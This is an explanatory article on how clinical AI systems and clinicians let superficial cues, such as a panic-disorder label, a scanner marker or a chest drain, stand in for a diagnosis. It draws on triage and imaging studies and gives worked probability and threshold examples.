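# Shortcut and proxy failures in clinical AI: when a superficial cue stands in for a diagnosis

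## What does it mean for a cue to stand in for a diagnosis?

Clinical AI systems estimate what is wrong with a patient, or how soon the patient needs care, from material such as images, health records and descriptions of symptoms. This material includes evidence of the disease itself and features that merely tend to accompany it. A system that treats an accompanying feature as conclusive can miss a serious illness. The error is often hard to notice because the same feature leads to the right answer in most patients.

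Suppose a 52-year-old woman arrives at an emergency department with a tight chest, shortness of breath and sweating. Her record lists panic disorder, which causes recurrent, unexpected attacks of intense fear. Either a panic attack or an acute coronary syndrome would explain all her symptoms. Acute coronary syndromes are emergencies, including heart attacks, in which the heart muscle suddenly gets too little blood. A 2026 review, *The Mental Health–Acute Coronary Syndrome Continuum*, describes the two as clinically indistinguishable without objective tests. Those tests are an electrocardiogram (ECG), which traces the heart's electrical activity, and a blood test for troponin, a protein that damaged heart muscle releases. Even a normal ECG does not rule out a coronary cause.

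A *cue* is any feature of the patient, the record, the image or the conversation that a clinician or model can use to reach a judgement. The entry "panic disorder" and the sweating are both cues. Hers is a *confounded case*, in which a prominent cue suggests one explanation but the symptoms also fit a more dangerous one.

The panic label has some value. *Anxiety about anxiety*, a survey of emergency clinicians, reports that only a small minority of patients with chest pain have a true emergency of the heart or lungs, while up to 58% have a panic or anxiety disorder. But the label records somebody's judgement about earlier attacks. *Panic disorder and incident coronary heart disease* points out that psychiatric rules do not allow a diagnosis of panic disorder when a medical condition directly causes the symptoms. Whoever made the entry should therefore have considered her heart at the time,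 but nobody has yet considered whether it is causing today's symptoms.

Several kinds of system might handle this patient, and the label would reach each of them differently.

- An image classifier takes in a picture, such as her chest X-ray, and puts out a probability for each of a set of findings. It may never receive the label, but the picture has cues of its own, such as the marks of a particular type of scanner.
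- A risk score computed from health records takes in coded entries (age, past diagnoses, medicines, laboratory results) and puts out a number, for instance the probability of a heart attack. Here the label can be one input among hundreds.
- A rule-based symptom checker asks questions in an order that its designers laid down and puts out a list of possible conditions or advice on where to seek care.
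- A large language model (LLM), a model trained on large amounts of text that produces text, takes in whatever the patient, a relative or a clinician writes. Its output can be a diagnosis, a level of urgency or a long conversation. The label may arrive as a remark in passing: "she has panic attacks."

### Three ways for the label to mislead

A cue may be correlated with a disease, or with its absence, only in the data at hand. For example, doctors at one hospital might enter "panic disorder" only after tests have ruled out a heart problem. Nobody with the label in that hospital's records would then have a heart attack on the same visit, and a risk score trained on those records could learn to treat the label as ruling one out. The rule would fail at another hospital, where family doctors had entered the label years before the visit. Such a rule is called a *shortcut*. It relies on a cue that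 is correlated with the disease in the training or test data, so it can work well for years where the model learned it, but it fails where the correlation does not hold. An image classifier that relies on scanner type has the same problem.

A related problem arises when a model is trained to predict a *proxy label*, a recorded quantity such as cost or a billing code that is used in place of the illness itself. The model in *A Parsimonious Machine Learning Model for Predicting Invasive Coronary Angiography Referral*, for example, predicts a decision about care: whether doctors will refer a patient for angiography, an invasive X-ray examination of the heart's arteries. If doctors referred patients with panic disorder less readily than others with equally diseased arteries, a model could predict referrals accurately and still be wrong about how diseased their arteries are.

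Overweighting is a different failure, in which the cue would be real evidence in any hospital, but the system gives it so much weight that it largely ignores other evidence. In an example with invented numbers, the woman's symptoms alone put the probability of a cardiac cause at 10%, and the panic label lowers it to 5%, or odds of 1 to 19. Her ECG then shows changes that are 20 times as common in patients with a cardiac cause as in patients without one. If those changes mean the same in people with and without panic disorder, the odds should become 20 to 19, or about 51%. Without the label, they would be 20 to 9, or about 69%. The label still matters after the ECG, but it is far from decisive. A system that still puts the probability near 5% has in effect discarded the ECG. That would be a bad mistake here, because panic attacks do not explain ECG changes of this kind or a raised troponin.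 Clinicians make a similar mistake, known as anchoring or diagnostic overshadowing.

Finally, a system can weigh all the evidence correctly and still give dangerous advice. At 5%, a cardiac cause is unlikely, and "panic attack" may well be the best single guess, but that doesn't settle whether the woman can safely go home. *Reasoning in Real World Clinical Care* (Sivanathan, Nageswaran and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar case. A 41-year-old woman tells a consumer triage tool that she has had a headache since the day before. The tool suggests tension headache and migraine and, when prompted, adds subarachnoid haemorrhage, a bleed around the brain. It then assigns her to routine follow-up. The pain had peaked within seconds, but she had not mentioned this and the tool had not asked. The case is an illustration in an opinion article, several of whose authors work at the company Atman Labs,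 so it isn't evidence of how often this happens, but it does show that a dangerous diagnosis can be on the list without affecting the advice.

### When should a cue change the action?

Suppose, again using an invented number, that missing a cardiac cause does 49 times as much harm as an unnecessary work-up (an ECG, blood tests and observation). If an unnecessary work-up does 1 unit of harm, and we assume for now that a work-up finds every cardiac cause, the expected harm per patient is as follows.

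| Probability of a cardiac cause | Harm if nobody gets a work-up | Harm if everybody gets one |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (symptoms alone) | 4.90 | 0.90 |
| 5% (symptoms and panic label) | 2.45 | 0.95 |
| 2% | 0.98 | 0.98 |
| 1% | 0.49 | 0.99 |

The two policies break even when the probability that the woman's heart is the cause is 2%. The label halves that probability to 5%, which makes the work-up less valuable but is still well above break-even. She should get the work-up with or without the label, even though 95 of every 100 patients like her will turn out not to have needed it.

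The general rule comes from a model that Djulbegovic, Hozo and colleagues (2018), in *The threshold model revisited*, credit to Pauker and Kassirer. Let *B* be the net benefit of acting when the patient has the disease, that is, how much better off she is than if nobody had acted. Let *H* be the net harm of acting when she does not have it. At probability *p*, acting is the better choice when *p* × *B* is greater than (1 − *p*) × *H*. Solving for the point where the two sides are equal gives

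threshold probability = 1 / (1 + *B*/*H*)

With *B*/*H* = 49, the threshold is 1/50, or 2%. The formula also gives *B*/*H* from a known threshold. *Extensions to decision curve analysis* gives the example of a man who would accept a prostate biopsy only if his risk of cancer were at least 20%. His choice implies that he considers a missed cancer four times as harmful as an unnecessary biopsy.

A cue should therefore change the action only when it moves the probability across the threshold. The panic label could do this if a miss were less harmful relative to a false alarm. If a miss were between 9 and 19 times as bad, the threshold would lie between 5% and 10%, and a label that lowered the probability from 10% to 5% would justify cancelling the work-up. The label could also change the action if the patient started at lower risk. If a younger person's symptoms suggested a probability of 3%,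 a label of the same evidential strength would lower it to about 1.4%, and under the original 2% threshold the work-up would no longer be worth its harms. Cues can also raise the probability, and a history that raises it from 1% to 4% should lead to a work-up that the symptoms alone would not justify.

The numbers in the example are close to those that emergency physicians discuss. The American College of Emergency Physicians cites an estimate that testing patients with suspected cardiac chest pain does more harm than good when the probability of disease is below about 2%. It also cites a survey of 1,029 emergency physicians in which 82% would accept a miss rate of at most 1% for major cardiac events within 30 days of discharge. That rate describes all discharged patients rather than setting a threshold for one patient, but if 1% were used as a threshold, it would imply that a miss is 99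 times as bad as an unnecessary work-up.

The formula has limits because Pauker and Kassirer's model concerned treatment when no further diagnostic information is available, whereas a work-up provides information, though imperfectly. *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980) addresses that situation with two thresholds, which depend on how reliable and how risky the test is. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, treat without testing above the higher one, and test only between them. A work-up that misses some heart attacks brings less benefit than the table assumes, so it becomes worth doing only at a higher probability.

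People also disagree about the harms. *Anxiety about anxiety* reports that a fruitless work-up for chest pain can last up to 48 hours and involve several tests, radiation and high cost. Some patients may mind this more than others, so Djulbegovic and colleagues add a weight for how the decision-maker values harm from the intervention against harm from the disease. If our patient minded an unnecessary work-up twice as much as the example assumes, her threshold would rise to about 3.9%, still below 5%. Djulbegovic and colleagues also note that clinicians have not used the threshold model widely, because its thresholds have often seemed implausibly far from those seen in practice. The formula can show how a cue ought to affect a decision once somebody has decided how to weigh the harms. That weighting is a value judgement, and a system that gives advice on urgency has one built in even if its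 developers never wrote it down.

### Diagnosis, triage and the Emergency Severity Index

*Triage* means deciding how urgently a patient needs care. A nurse can do this correctly without knowing what is wrong, and a doctor who names the likeliest disease can still misjudge the urgency. Sivanathan and colleagues describe safe triage as "a sequential decision under asymmetric cost", meaning that whoever performs it must keep choosing what to ask next, and that one catastrophic miss outweighs many false alarms. Triage includes looking for *red flags*, which are symptoms or signs that call for urgent assessment whatever the most likely diagnosis is.

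According to the Emergency Nurses Association's *Emergency Severity Index Handbook* (2023), 94% of emergency departments in the United States sort patients with the Emergency Severity Index (ESI), a five-level scale from 1 (most urgent) to 5 (least urgent). The nurse works through four decision points, first asking whether the patient needs an immediate lifesaving intervention and, if not, whether the presentation is high-risk. If neither applies, the nurse estimates how many types of resource, such as laboratory tests, imaging or intravenous fluids, the patient will need. The nurse then checks whether the vital signs suggest more danger than the first impression did. Stable patients belong at level 3 if they will need two or more types of resource, level 4 if they will need one, and level 5 if they will need none.

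The panic label causes harm at the second of these questions. A nurse who thinks the woman's chest pain may be cardiac will judge it high-risk and assign level 2. A nurse who attributes the pain to panic may still expect an ECG and a blood test, which count as two resources, and assign level 3, so the patient waits behind others. Training materials can encourage this reading. The Emergency Nurses Association acknowledges that some practice cases in the previous edition of its handbook reinforced bias and did not reflect best practice on abnormal vital signs, "particularly regarding sepsis and anxiety."

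The threshold formula gives a yes or no for one patient, but a triage nurse in a crowded department must also decide who goes first. If two people with the same symptoms arrive together and only one bed is free, it may be reasonable to give it to the one without the panic label, but that does not justify sending the other one home.

*Under-triage* means assigning less urgency than the reference judgement requires, and *over-triage* means assigning more. No reference judgement is perfect. *A fast emergency department triage score* (Riedel, Espejo and colleagues, 2023) used death and hospital admission as proxies for how acutely ill patients had been. *Evaluation of Version 4 of the Emergency Severity Index* (Sax, Warton and colleagues, 2023) worked back from the care each patient went on to receive. For example, a patient at level 3 counted as under-triaged if staff later carried out one of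 a list of critical interventions. This method made it possible to assess 5.3 million visits to 21 Californian emergency departments, but it can miss under-triage when staff never recognise the illness. If they mistake a heart attack for panic and send the patient home, the record of that visit contains no critical intervention, so the patient does not count as under-triaged.

### Why an average can hide the problem

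The results from Sax and colleagues show how much the choice of measure matters. Nurses under-triaged only 3.3% of all patients and over-triaged 28.9%, but they assigned level 1 or 2 to just 65.9% of patients who needed a critical intervention. The other third or so, assigned to levels 3 to 5, included people with strokes who needed clot-dissolving drugs and people in septic shock. Critically ill patients are so rare that they have little effect on the overall rates. Roughly 28,400 patients, about 0.5% of all visits, needed a lifesaving intervention within an hour of arrival, so a department could assign every one of them the wrong level and lose only about half a percentage point of overall accuracy.

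An average score can hide all three failures in this way. A shortcut raises accuracy as long as the test patients come from the same hospital as the training patients, because the misleading correlation holds for both. Overweighting a prominent cue lowers accuracy only slightly, because the cue is usually right. In the invented example, a system that attributed every labelled patient's chest pain to panic would correctly rule out a cardiac cause in 95% of them and miss every cardiac case. If labelled patients made up one in twenty of the test set, those misses would lower the overall score by a quarter of a percentage point. Wrong advice about urgency doesn't affect the score if the test counts only the leading diagnosis.

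Evaluations of LLMs show signs of the same gap. Sivanathan and colleagues cite a study in which an OpenAI model outperformed attending physicians at diagnosing real emergency department cases, but was not significantly better at including the diagnoses that are dangerous to miss. They also cite a study of an LLM-based decision-support system in sixteen Kenyan primary-care clinics. Its guidance agreed with local guidelines in 99% of cases, but 7.8% of encounters contained an actively harmful recommendation. Omitting a critical possible diagnosis accounted for 31.6% of the harmful recommendations. A follow-up review found no resulting harm to patients.

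Sivanathan and colleagues want evaluators to weight errors by the harm they cause and to report under-triage of dangerous conditions separately. They would also count over-triage. This seems right, because a system that sent everyone with chest pain to hospital would never under-triage one of them because of a panic label, but it would fill emergency departments with people who did not need to be there.

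## How do clinicians make this mistake?

Doctors and nurses were mistaking physical illness for panic long before software did. Psychologists and physicians use three overlapping terms for how this happens: anchoring, premature closure and diagnostic overshadowing. The distinctions matter because a remedy for one may have no effect on another.

### Anchoring and premature closure

In 1974 the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman described an experiment in which volunteers watched a wheel of fortune stop at either 10 or 65. The volunteers then estimated what percentage of African countries belonged to the United Nations. The median estimate was 25% among people who had seen 10 and 45% among those who had seen 65. The number was irrelevant to the question, but people seemed to start from it and adjust too little.

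Pat Croskerry, a Canadian emergency physician, did much to bring this idea into medicine in the early 2000s. In clinical use, *anchoring* means staying too close to an early piece of information after later evidence should have changed the judgement. According to *Distinguishing anchoring from confirmation bias in diagnostic vignette studies*, the anchor may be a triage label, a preliminary test result or a colleague's first impression. Unlike the number on the wheel, this information is usually relevant to the case. *Significance testing as perverse probabilistic reasoning* defines anchoring as setting a final probability inappropriately close to a starting value, which covers both situations. In the earlier example of the woman with the panic label, her ECG should have raised the probability of a cardiac cause from 5% to about 51%. A doctor who raised it only to 10% would have anchored,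 even though 5% was a good starting point.

*Premature closure* means that a clinician stops investigating because the answer already seems clear. The woman's doctor makes this mistake if panic seems so obvious that the doctor never orders an ECG. A doctor who sees the ECG changes and explains them away is anchoring instead. A rule that everyone with chest pain gets an ECG would prevent the premature closure but not the anchoring.

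### Diagnostic overshadowing

Steven Reiss, Grant Levitan and Joseph Szyszko introduced the term *diagnostic overshadowing* in 1982, in research on how clinicians miss mental illness in people with intellectual disability. They gave psychologists a written description of a person with a debilitating fear. The psychologists were less likely to see the fear as a sign of mental illness if the description also indicated an intellectual disability.

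Later writers applied the idea to people whose mental illness hides a physical one. *Diagnostic overshadowing* (Hallyburton, 2022) reviews 25 publications on this version and defines overshadowing as wrongly attributing symptoms of one illness to another that the patient is already known to have. Anchoring and premature closure are possible explanations for this error. *Diagnostic Overshadowing* (Lazris, Roth and colleagues, 2023) adds a third, implicit bias, meaning preconceptions about a group of people.

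Lazris and colleagues illustrate the error with a 75-year-old nursing-home resident who had dementia and severe anxiety and often shouted that she was dying. One morning she was quieter than usual and said her head felt as if it were exploding. Her physician told her to calm down and prescribed a sedative. A few hours later she was barely conscious, and she died that day of a large brain bleed. Her frequent shouting had made the new complaint easy to discount, although both the headache and the change in her behaviour were red flags.

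### What happened when a triage note mentioned heart failure

Much of the research on these errors uses invented cases or small samples. *Evidence for Anchoring Bias During Physician Decision-Making* (Ly, Shekelle and Song, 2023) examined 108,019 emergency visits to 104 Veterans Affairs facilities in the United States between 2011 and 2018. Every patient had congestive heart failure, in which the heart pumps too weakly, and had arrived short of breath. Possible causes included worsening heart failure and pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs that can be fatal and needs different treatment.

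Before the doctor sees a patient, a triage nurse records a "patient visit reason". In 4.1% of visits, this note mentioned heart failure, as in "SOB/CHF" (shortness of breath, congestive heart failure). The other notes might say only "shortness of breath". All the patients already had a heart failure diagnosis in their records, so the mention did not reveal a new condition.

Ly and colleagues used regression to adjust for factors such as age, the severity and duration of heart failure, earlier clots, recent cancer or surgery, a fast heart rate and low oxygen. They also compared visits to the same physician, so stable differences in caution between doctors could not explain the result.

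| Outcome, after adjustment | Note mentions heart failure | Note does not | Difference (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any test for pulmonary embolism | 8.8% | 13.4% | −4.6 points (−5.7 to −3.5) |
| Time from arrival to that test | 90.4 min | 74.9 min | +15.5 min (5.7 to 25.3) |
| Blood test for heart failure (BNP) | 78.0% | 71.1% | +6.9 points (4.3 to 9.4) |
| Embolism diagnosed in the emergency department | 0.08% | 0.23% | −0.15 points (−0.23 to −0.08) |
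| Embolism diagnosed within 30 days | 1.2% | 1.1% | +0.06 points (−0.23 to 0.36) |

When the note mentioned heart failure, doctors were about a third less likely to test for a clot, and the patients they did test waited longer. Within 30 days, doctors had diagnosed clots about equally often whether or not the note mentioned heart failure, so lower risk doesn't seem to justify the difference in testing. Ly and colleagues conclude that the mention was associated with delay in finding clots that were already there.

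Nobody assigned the notes at random, though people often call this design a natural experiment. Patients whose notes mentioned heart failure had lived with it longer on average and had fewer recorded risk factors for a clot. Adjusting for these differences reduced the gap in testing only from 5.2 to 4.6 percentage points, which is somewhat reassuring. But the adjustment cannot rule out differences that the records did not capture, such as coughing up blood, swollen legs or the nurse's own knowledge of a patient who kept returning with worsening heart failure. It also cannot separate the effect of the note from the effect of what the patient told the doctor. A patient who told the nurse "it's my heart failure again" may have told the doctor the same thing, and that could have influenced the doctor more than the note did.

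The finding on diagnosis is also less secure than the finding on testing. Only about 4,400 visits had a note that mentioned heart failure. In the unadjusted data, doctors diagnosed an embolism in the emergency department at 0.05% of these visits, or roughly two patients. At the other group's rate, they would have diagnosed about eleven. The 30-day comparison is imprecise too, with a confidence interval that runs from a risk about a fifth lower than the other group's to about a third higher. It also counts any clot found within 30 days as present at the first visit, and it misses clots that nobody found.

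Even if the note caused the drop in testing, the result does not show that anchoring was the mechanism. Doctors may have underestimated the probability of a clot, or they may have stopped looking once heart failure seemed a sufficient explanation, and a record of the tests they ordered does not show which. In *Anchoring to a Diagnosis?*, their reply to critics, Ly and Song (2023) agree that earlier anchoring research concerned numbers and that controlled experiments with diagnoses would be useful. The patients were mostly elderly men, and Ly and colleagues do not know whether the delays harmed them.

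### What emergency staff report about patients with mental illness

Van Nieuwenhuizen, Henderson and colleagues (2012) interviewed 25 emergency clinicians for *Emergency department staff views and experiences on diagnostic overshadowing*. The clinicians described overshadowing as a significant problem. They blamed it on gaps in knowledge and information, attitudes towards mental illness and frequent attenders, and difficulty working with mental health services under a four-hour target for discharge. Some also said colleagues avoided patients with a psychiatric diagnosis for fear of violence.

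*Diagnostic Overshadowing and Other Challenges Involved in the Diagnostic Process* (Shefer, Henderson and colleagues, 2014) reports interviews with 18 doctors and 21 nurses at four London hospitals. About half worked in emergency departments and half in the psychiatric teams that assess patients there. Thirty of the 39 (77%) recalled at least one case in which a psychiatric disorder had interfered with the diagnosis of a physical illness. Two patients had died after refusing examination, and there was no record that staff had assessed whether the patients were capable of making that decision. Five others suffered irreversible damage, including one who became paraplegic.

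The interviewees also recalled eleven near misses. Typically, emergency staff had declared a patient "medically clear", but the psychiatric team insisted on further tests, which found a physical illness, in one case liver failure. A psychiatric nurse remembered a man screaming in pain whom colleagues had taken for psychotic. The nurse noticed his foot was badly swollen, and an X-ray showed it was shattered.

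The 77% that Lazris and colleagues present as an error rate is the share of staff who could remember a case, some of them after decades of practice. None of this evidence shows how often the error happens. Seventeen of the 39 did not think that patients with a history of mental illness ran a higher risk of misdiagnosis in their hospital. Fifteen thought the risk was mainly limited to complex presentations or to patients who refused examination or treatment. The other seven were more critical, and six of them worked in psychiatric teams.

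The staff's experience may help explain the disagreement. When psychiatric teams asked for more tests, the results usually showed no physical illness. Shefer and colleagues think this may have convinced emergency staff that such requests were excessive. A doctor who learns from these cases will trust the psychiatric label more each time, and that trust will usually be justified.

Interviewees mostly attributed the errors to confusing symptoms and poor communication, with crowding and time pressure as background factors. *It's not in my head*, a study of patients' experiences, objects that such explanations shift the blame onto the patient. Shefer and colleagues anticipate this objection and say that staff remain responsible for the diagnosis, however difficult the patient is to assess.

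Liberati, Jayaprakash and colleagues (2026) observed and interviewed patients, carers and staff in three English hospitals for *An ethnographic study of diagnosis of physical illness*. They describe people trying to compensate by playing down a psychiatric history or emphasising red flags, and clinicians doing so by being extra cautious. The effects ranged from too little attention to physical symptoms to too much investigation.

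### How much more often do clinicians miss physical illness?

The broadest evidence is a systematic review, *Diagnostic inequalities relating to physical healthcare among people with mental health conditions* (Liberati, Kelly and colleagues, 2025). Of 37 studies with a sound comparison group, 29 found a statistically significant link between mental health conditions and undiagnosed or late-diagnosed physical illness. But people with these conditions may seek help later, which could also delay diagnosis, so the 15 studies that looked only at what happened after patients sought care are better evidence of clinicians' mistakes. Fourteen of them found some evidence of a higher risk of error, although only one used cases in which an independent review had confirmed the error.

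One of the 15 is directly relevant to the woman with chest pain. Sharp and colleagues examined 44,473 hospital encounters for heart attacks in an American health system. They counted a heart attack as missed if an emergency department had diagnosed nonspecific chest pain or breathlessness in the previous 30 days. By this measure, doctors had missed 1.9% of heart attacks in patients with anxiety and 1.2% in the comparison group. The relative difference is sizeable, but it amounts to only about seven extra misses per 1,000 heart attacks in patients with anxiety. After adjustment, the odds of a miss were 1.48 times as high for people with mental health conditions in general. Some of these may not have been misses, since a person with panic disorder may go to hospital with chest pain and have an unrelated heart attack three weeks later.

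The results for cancer vary. Among English patients with red-flag signs of colon cancer, the median time from consultation to diagnosis was 224 days for those with a mental health condition and 126 days for those without. A Danish study of lung cancer found no difference between patients with and without depression.

Two experiments in the review used what AI researchers call a *counterfactual pair*, two versions of one case that differ only in the cue under test. McDonald and colleagues gave 60 nurses a description of a man with a possible heart attack. Nurses who read that he took medication for schizophrenia put the probability of a heart attack at 35.0% on average, compared with 50.6% for those who read about no psychiatric medication. Anti-anxiety medication made almost no difference, with an average of 49.5%. Isbell and colleagues gave 59 physicians a case of pernicious anaemia, a blood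 disorder caused by a lack of vitamin B12. The correct diagnosis was reached by 40.7% of physicians when the patient had a history of depression and 59.4% when there was none, but in so small a sample this difference could easily be due to chance. The gap was clear only among physicians who ordered few tests, which looks more like premature closure than anchoring.

There is less evidence on intellectual disability and autism. Liberati and colleagues excluded intellectual disability from their review and call for a separate systematic assessment, and none of their six groups of mental health conditions covers autism. Lazris and colleagues cite research from 1990 in which overshadowing grew with the degree of intellectual disability, and experienced clinicians were less likely than inexperienced ones to look beyond the disability. They also cite a later review that found overshadowing equally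 common among trainees and practising clinicians, so it is unclear whether experience makes overshadowing more likely.

### Is it bias only in hindsight?

Early cues are usually informative, but reviewers tend to see only the cases in which those cues misled somebody. In the example from the previous section, a doctor who attributes a labelled patient's chest pain to panic is right 95 times in 100. If a hospital investigates only the other five, it will conclude each time that the doctor relied too much on the label. *Cognitive biases in clinical decision-making in prehospital critical care* cites a registry study with this weakness. The study covered patients admitted to ordinary wards but moved to intensive care within 48 hours, and it identified anchoring as the most prominent bias behind the mistaken diagnoses. Such a registry cannot show how often the same thinking sent patients to the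 right ward.

The objection is a good reason to distrust verdicts of "bias" on individual cases, but it is much weaker against studies that compare whole groups. Ly and colleagues looked at everybody who met their criteria, without picking out failures or judging any doctor's decision. They found that a mention of heart failure predicted less testing but did not detectably predict fewer clots. In the paired experiments, each group of clinicians read the same symptoms, and nobody chose the cases because a patient had come to harm.

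An informative cue can still be a poor reason to stop investigating. Given the harms assumed earlier, the woman needs a work-up despite the panic label, regardless of how her case turns out.

### Can training or checklists prevent it?

Trials of ways to reduce such errors have had modest results. Sherbino and colleagues reported in 2014 that teaching medical students "cognitive forcing strategies", deliberate routines for questioning a first diagnosis, did not reduce their errors. In a small randomised trial of diagnostic checklists among family physicians, published in 2015, Ely and Graber found no significant difference in diagnostic errors. Mamede and colleagues had more success in 2010 with a related error, in which a recently seen case makes the same diagnosis come to mind too easily. Doctors in training did better on misleading written cases when they went back over the evidence in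 a structured way. Knowing about a bias may therefore help less than rechecking the evidence about the particular patient, but doctors have less time for that in a crowded emergency department than with a written case.

Another possibility is to change the information that reaches doctors. Ly and colleagues suggest giving them the patient's symptoms and signs instead of specific diagnoses, but did not test this. Based on their data, it might help with clots in the lungs, but withholding a history can also remove useful evidence. A less drastic option is a second look by somebody outside the emergency team, which is how the eleven near misses in London were found.

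### How the error enters the record

If the woman's doctor sends her home with a diagnosis of "panic attack", that judgement becomes part of her record, which will have no results from tests that nobody ordered. The next doctor will see one more apparent episode of panic, and any model that uses her history will have that episode in its input.

The error can also end up in a model's training labels. Suppose a developer used the Veterans Affairs visits to train a model to predict pulmonary embolism. If the label were the diagnosis made in the emergency department, patients whose notes mentioned heart failure would appear to have about a third of the risk of other patients (0.08% against 0.23%). If the label were a diagnosis within 30 days, the two groups would appear to have about the same risk (1.2% against 1.1%). A model trained on the emergency diagnoses could therefore learn the clinicians'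 error, and its mistakes would be scored as correct if it were tested against more diagnoses from the same departments.

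## How does a trained model come to rely on a shortcut?

A model can learn to rely on a shortcut even if every label in its training data is correct. To train an image classifier, developers give a neural network thousands of images, each with a label such as "pneumonia" or "no pneumonia". The network computes a probability from the pixels of each image, using millions of adjustable numbers called weights. A formula called the loss measures how far that probability is from the label. The training program repeatedly adjusts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the average loss. Using a feature that predicts the label lowers the loss, whether the feature is a sign of the disease or merely accompanies it.

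### An example with 1,000 patients

Suppose, with invented numbers, that a hospital trains a network on chest X-rays from 500 ill and 500 well patients. A small metal marker appears in the corner of the image for 90% of the ill patients and 10% of the well ones, because the ward with the sickest patients happens to use them. A faint shadow in the lung, which is a true sign of the illness, appears in 85% of the ill patients and 15% of the well ones. At a second hospital, half the patients in each group have the marker.

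| Rule | Ill patients found (of 500) | Well patients cleared (of 500) | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Marker only, training hospital | 450 | 450 | 90% |
| Shadow only, training hospital | 425 | 425 | 85% |
| Marker only, second hospital | 250 | 250 | 50% |
| Shadow only, second hospital | 425 | 425 | 85% |

At the training hospital, the marker predicts illness more accurately than the shadow does. At the second hospital, the marker rule is only 50% accurate, as it would be at any hospital where the marker was equally common in ill and well patients. It misses every ill patient who lacks the marker. If nobody had the marker, the rule would clear all 500 well patients and miss all 500 ill ones.

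A network that uses both features can still make the same decisions as the marker rule. Assume that within each group the shadow is equally common with and without the marker. The presence of the marker then multiplies the odds of illness by 9 and its absence divides them by 9, while the presence or absence of the shadow multiplies or divides them by about 5.7. A patient with the shadow but no marker has odds of 5.7 to 9, or a probability of illness of about 39%. With a cut-off of 50%, the network therefore follows the marker whenever the two features disagree, so it makes the same 900 correct decisions as the marker rule and fails in the same way at the second hospital. A lower cut-off would flag this patient but cause more false alarms.

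A network is also more likely to rely on the marker because it is easier to learn. The marker is bright and looks much the same in every image, so small changes to the weights are enough to detect it, whereas a faint shadow varies from patient to patient. Using the marker also slows learning of the shadow. With the usual loss for this kind of task, each image changes the weights in proportion to the gap between the predicted probability and the label. If the network starts by predicting 50% for every patient, the gap is 0.5 on every image. After it has learned the marker, the gap is 0.1 for 900 patients and 0.9 for the other 100, an average of 0.18. The weight changes that would help it learn the shadow shrink in the same proportion, by nearly two-thirds.

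Developers also tend to stop training when results on a held-back group of patients stop improving. If those patients come from the same hospital, the marker also predicts their diagnoses, and training may end before the network has learned much about the shadow.

### Hospital identity and pneumonia

Zech, Badgeley and colleagues (2018) tested for this problem in *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia*, using 158,323 chest X-rays from the National Institutes of Health (NIH), Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and a network of hospitals in Indiana. They used convolutional neural networks, which pass small filters across an image to pick out patterns. Pneumonia was far more common in the Mount Sinai images (34.2%) than in those from the NIH (1.2%) or Indiana (1.0%). Many Mount Sinai patients were too unstable to travel to the radiology department, and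 the labelling software there was also more likely to count possible pneumonia as pneumonia.

The study measured performance by the area under the curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with the disease than to one without it. Random guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A network trained on images from both Mount Sinai and the NIH reached 0.931 on new patients from the two hospitals combined, but only 0.815 on patients from Indiana.

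Even the 0.931 was misleading, because most of the apparent gain from pooling the images came from comparing patients at different hospitals. The same network scored 0.805 among Mount Sinai patients alone and 0.733 among NIH patients alone, about the same as networks trained at each hospital separately (0.802 and 0.750). Pooling had therefore not clearly improved the network's ability to tell apart patients at the same hospital, which is what a doctor there needs. A rule that ignored the images and ranked every Mount Sinai patient above every NIH patient scored 0.861.

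A network trained to identify which hospital an image came from was correct for 99.95% of the NIH images. Metal tokens that mark the left or right side of the body helped, but most regions of an image were enough on their own to identify the hospital, perhaps because hospitals process or compress images differently.

To test whether a network would use this when detecting pneumonia, Zech and colleagues built five training sets of 20,000 patients, half from each hospital. In every set, 5% of patients had pneumonia, and only the split of those cases between the hospitals varied.

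| Pneumonia in the training data | AUC, same two hospitals | AUC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|
| Mount Sinai 9.9%, NIH 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| Mount Sinai 9%, NIH 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| Both 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| Mount Sinai 1%, NIH 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| Mount Sinai 0.1%, NIH 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The more strongly the hospital predicted the label, the better the network did on images from the hospitals it was trained on, regardless of which hospital had more pneumonia. This is strong evidence for the mechanism because the researchers set the correlation. The size of the performance drop elsewhere is less certain. Indiana supplied only 39 images with pneumonia, and the confidence intervals for its results in the top and middle rows overlap.

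Training a model for use at a single hospital doesn't necessarily avoid the problem. Another network sorted 6,254 portable X-rays from Mount Sinai into emergency department and inpatient images without error. Pneumonia was more common among the inpatients (41.1% against 32.8%), so a model could use the department as a cue for the disease. The researchers learned only later, by looking through the images by hand, that the two departments had scanners from different manufacturers and that the archive stored the emergency images with light and dark reversed.

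### Chest drains and surgical ink

Zech and colleagues also warned that a cue might work in every hospital and still be of little use. A pneumothorax, for example, is air between the lung and the chest wall, which can make the lung collapse. Doctors often treat it by inserting a chest drain, a tube that is much easier to see on an X-ray than a thin rim of air, so a network might learn to detect the drain instead of the pneumothorax.

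Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues (2019), in *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging*, examined a network trained on the 112,120 NIH images. A radiologist reviewing its mistakes noticed that many of the missed pneumothoraces had no drain. The team then labelled the drains in the test images and found an AUC of 0.94 for pneumothoraces with a drain and 0.77 for those without, compared with 0.87 overall. Because 80% of the pneumothoraces had a drain, the overall AUC mostly reflected the easier cases. These were also less urgent, since an untreated pneumothorax can kill and a treated one is usually benign.

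The gap in AUC does not by itself prove that the network relied on drains, because patients who need a drain may have a larger pneumothorax, which would be easier to see anyway. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) offers more direct evidence. In two collections of chest X-rays, models gave a higher probability of pneumothorax when a drain was present, whether or not the patient had the condition.

A model can do worse on some cases because they are harder to diagnose, even without a misleading cue. Oakden-Rayner and colleagues also tested a network that found 98.1% of hip fractures overall but only 90.0% of subtle ones, which are harder to see. A poor result in one group of patients is a reason to look for a shortcut, but it takes further tests to show whether there is one.

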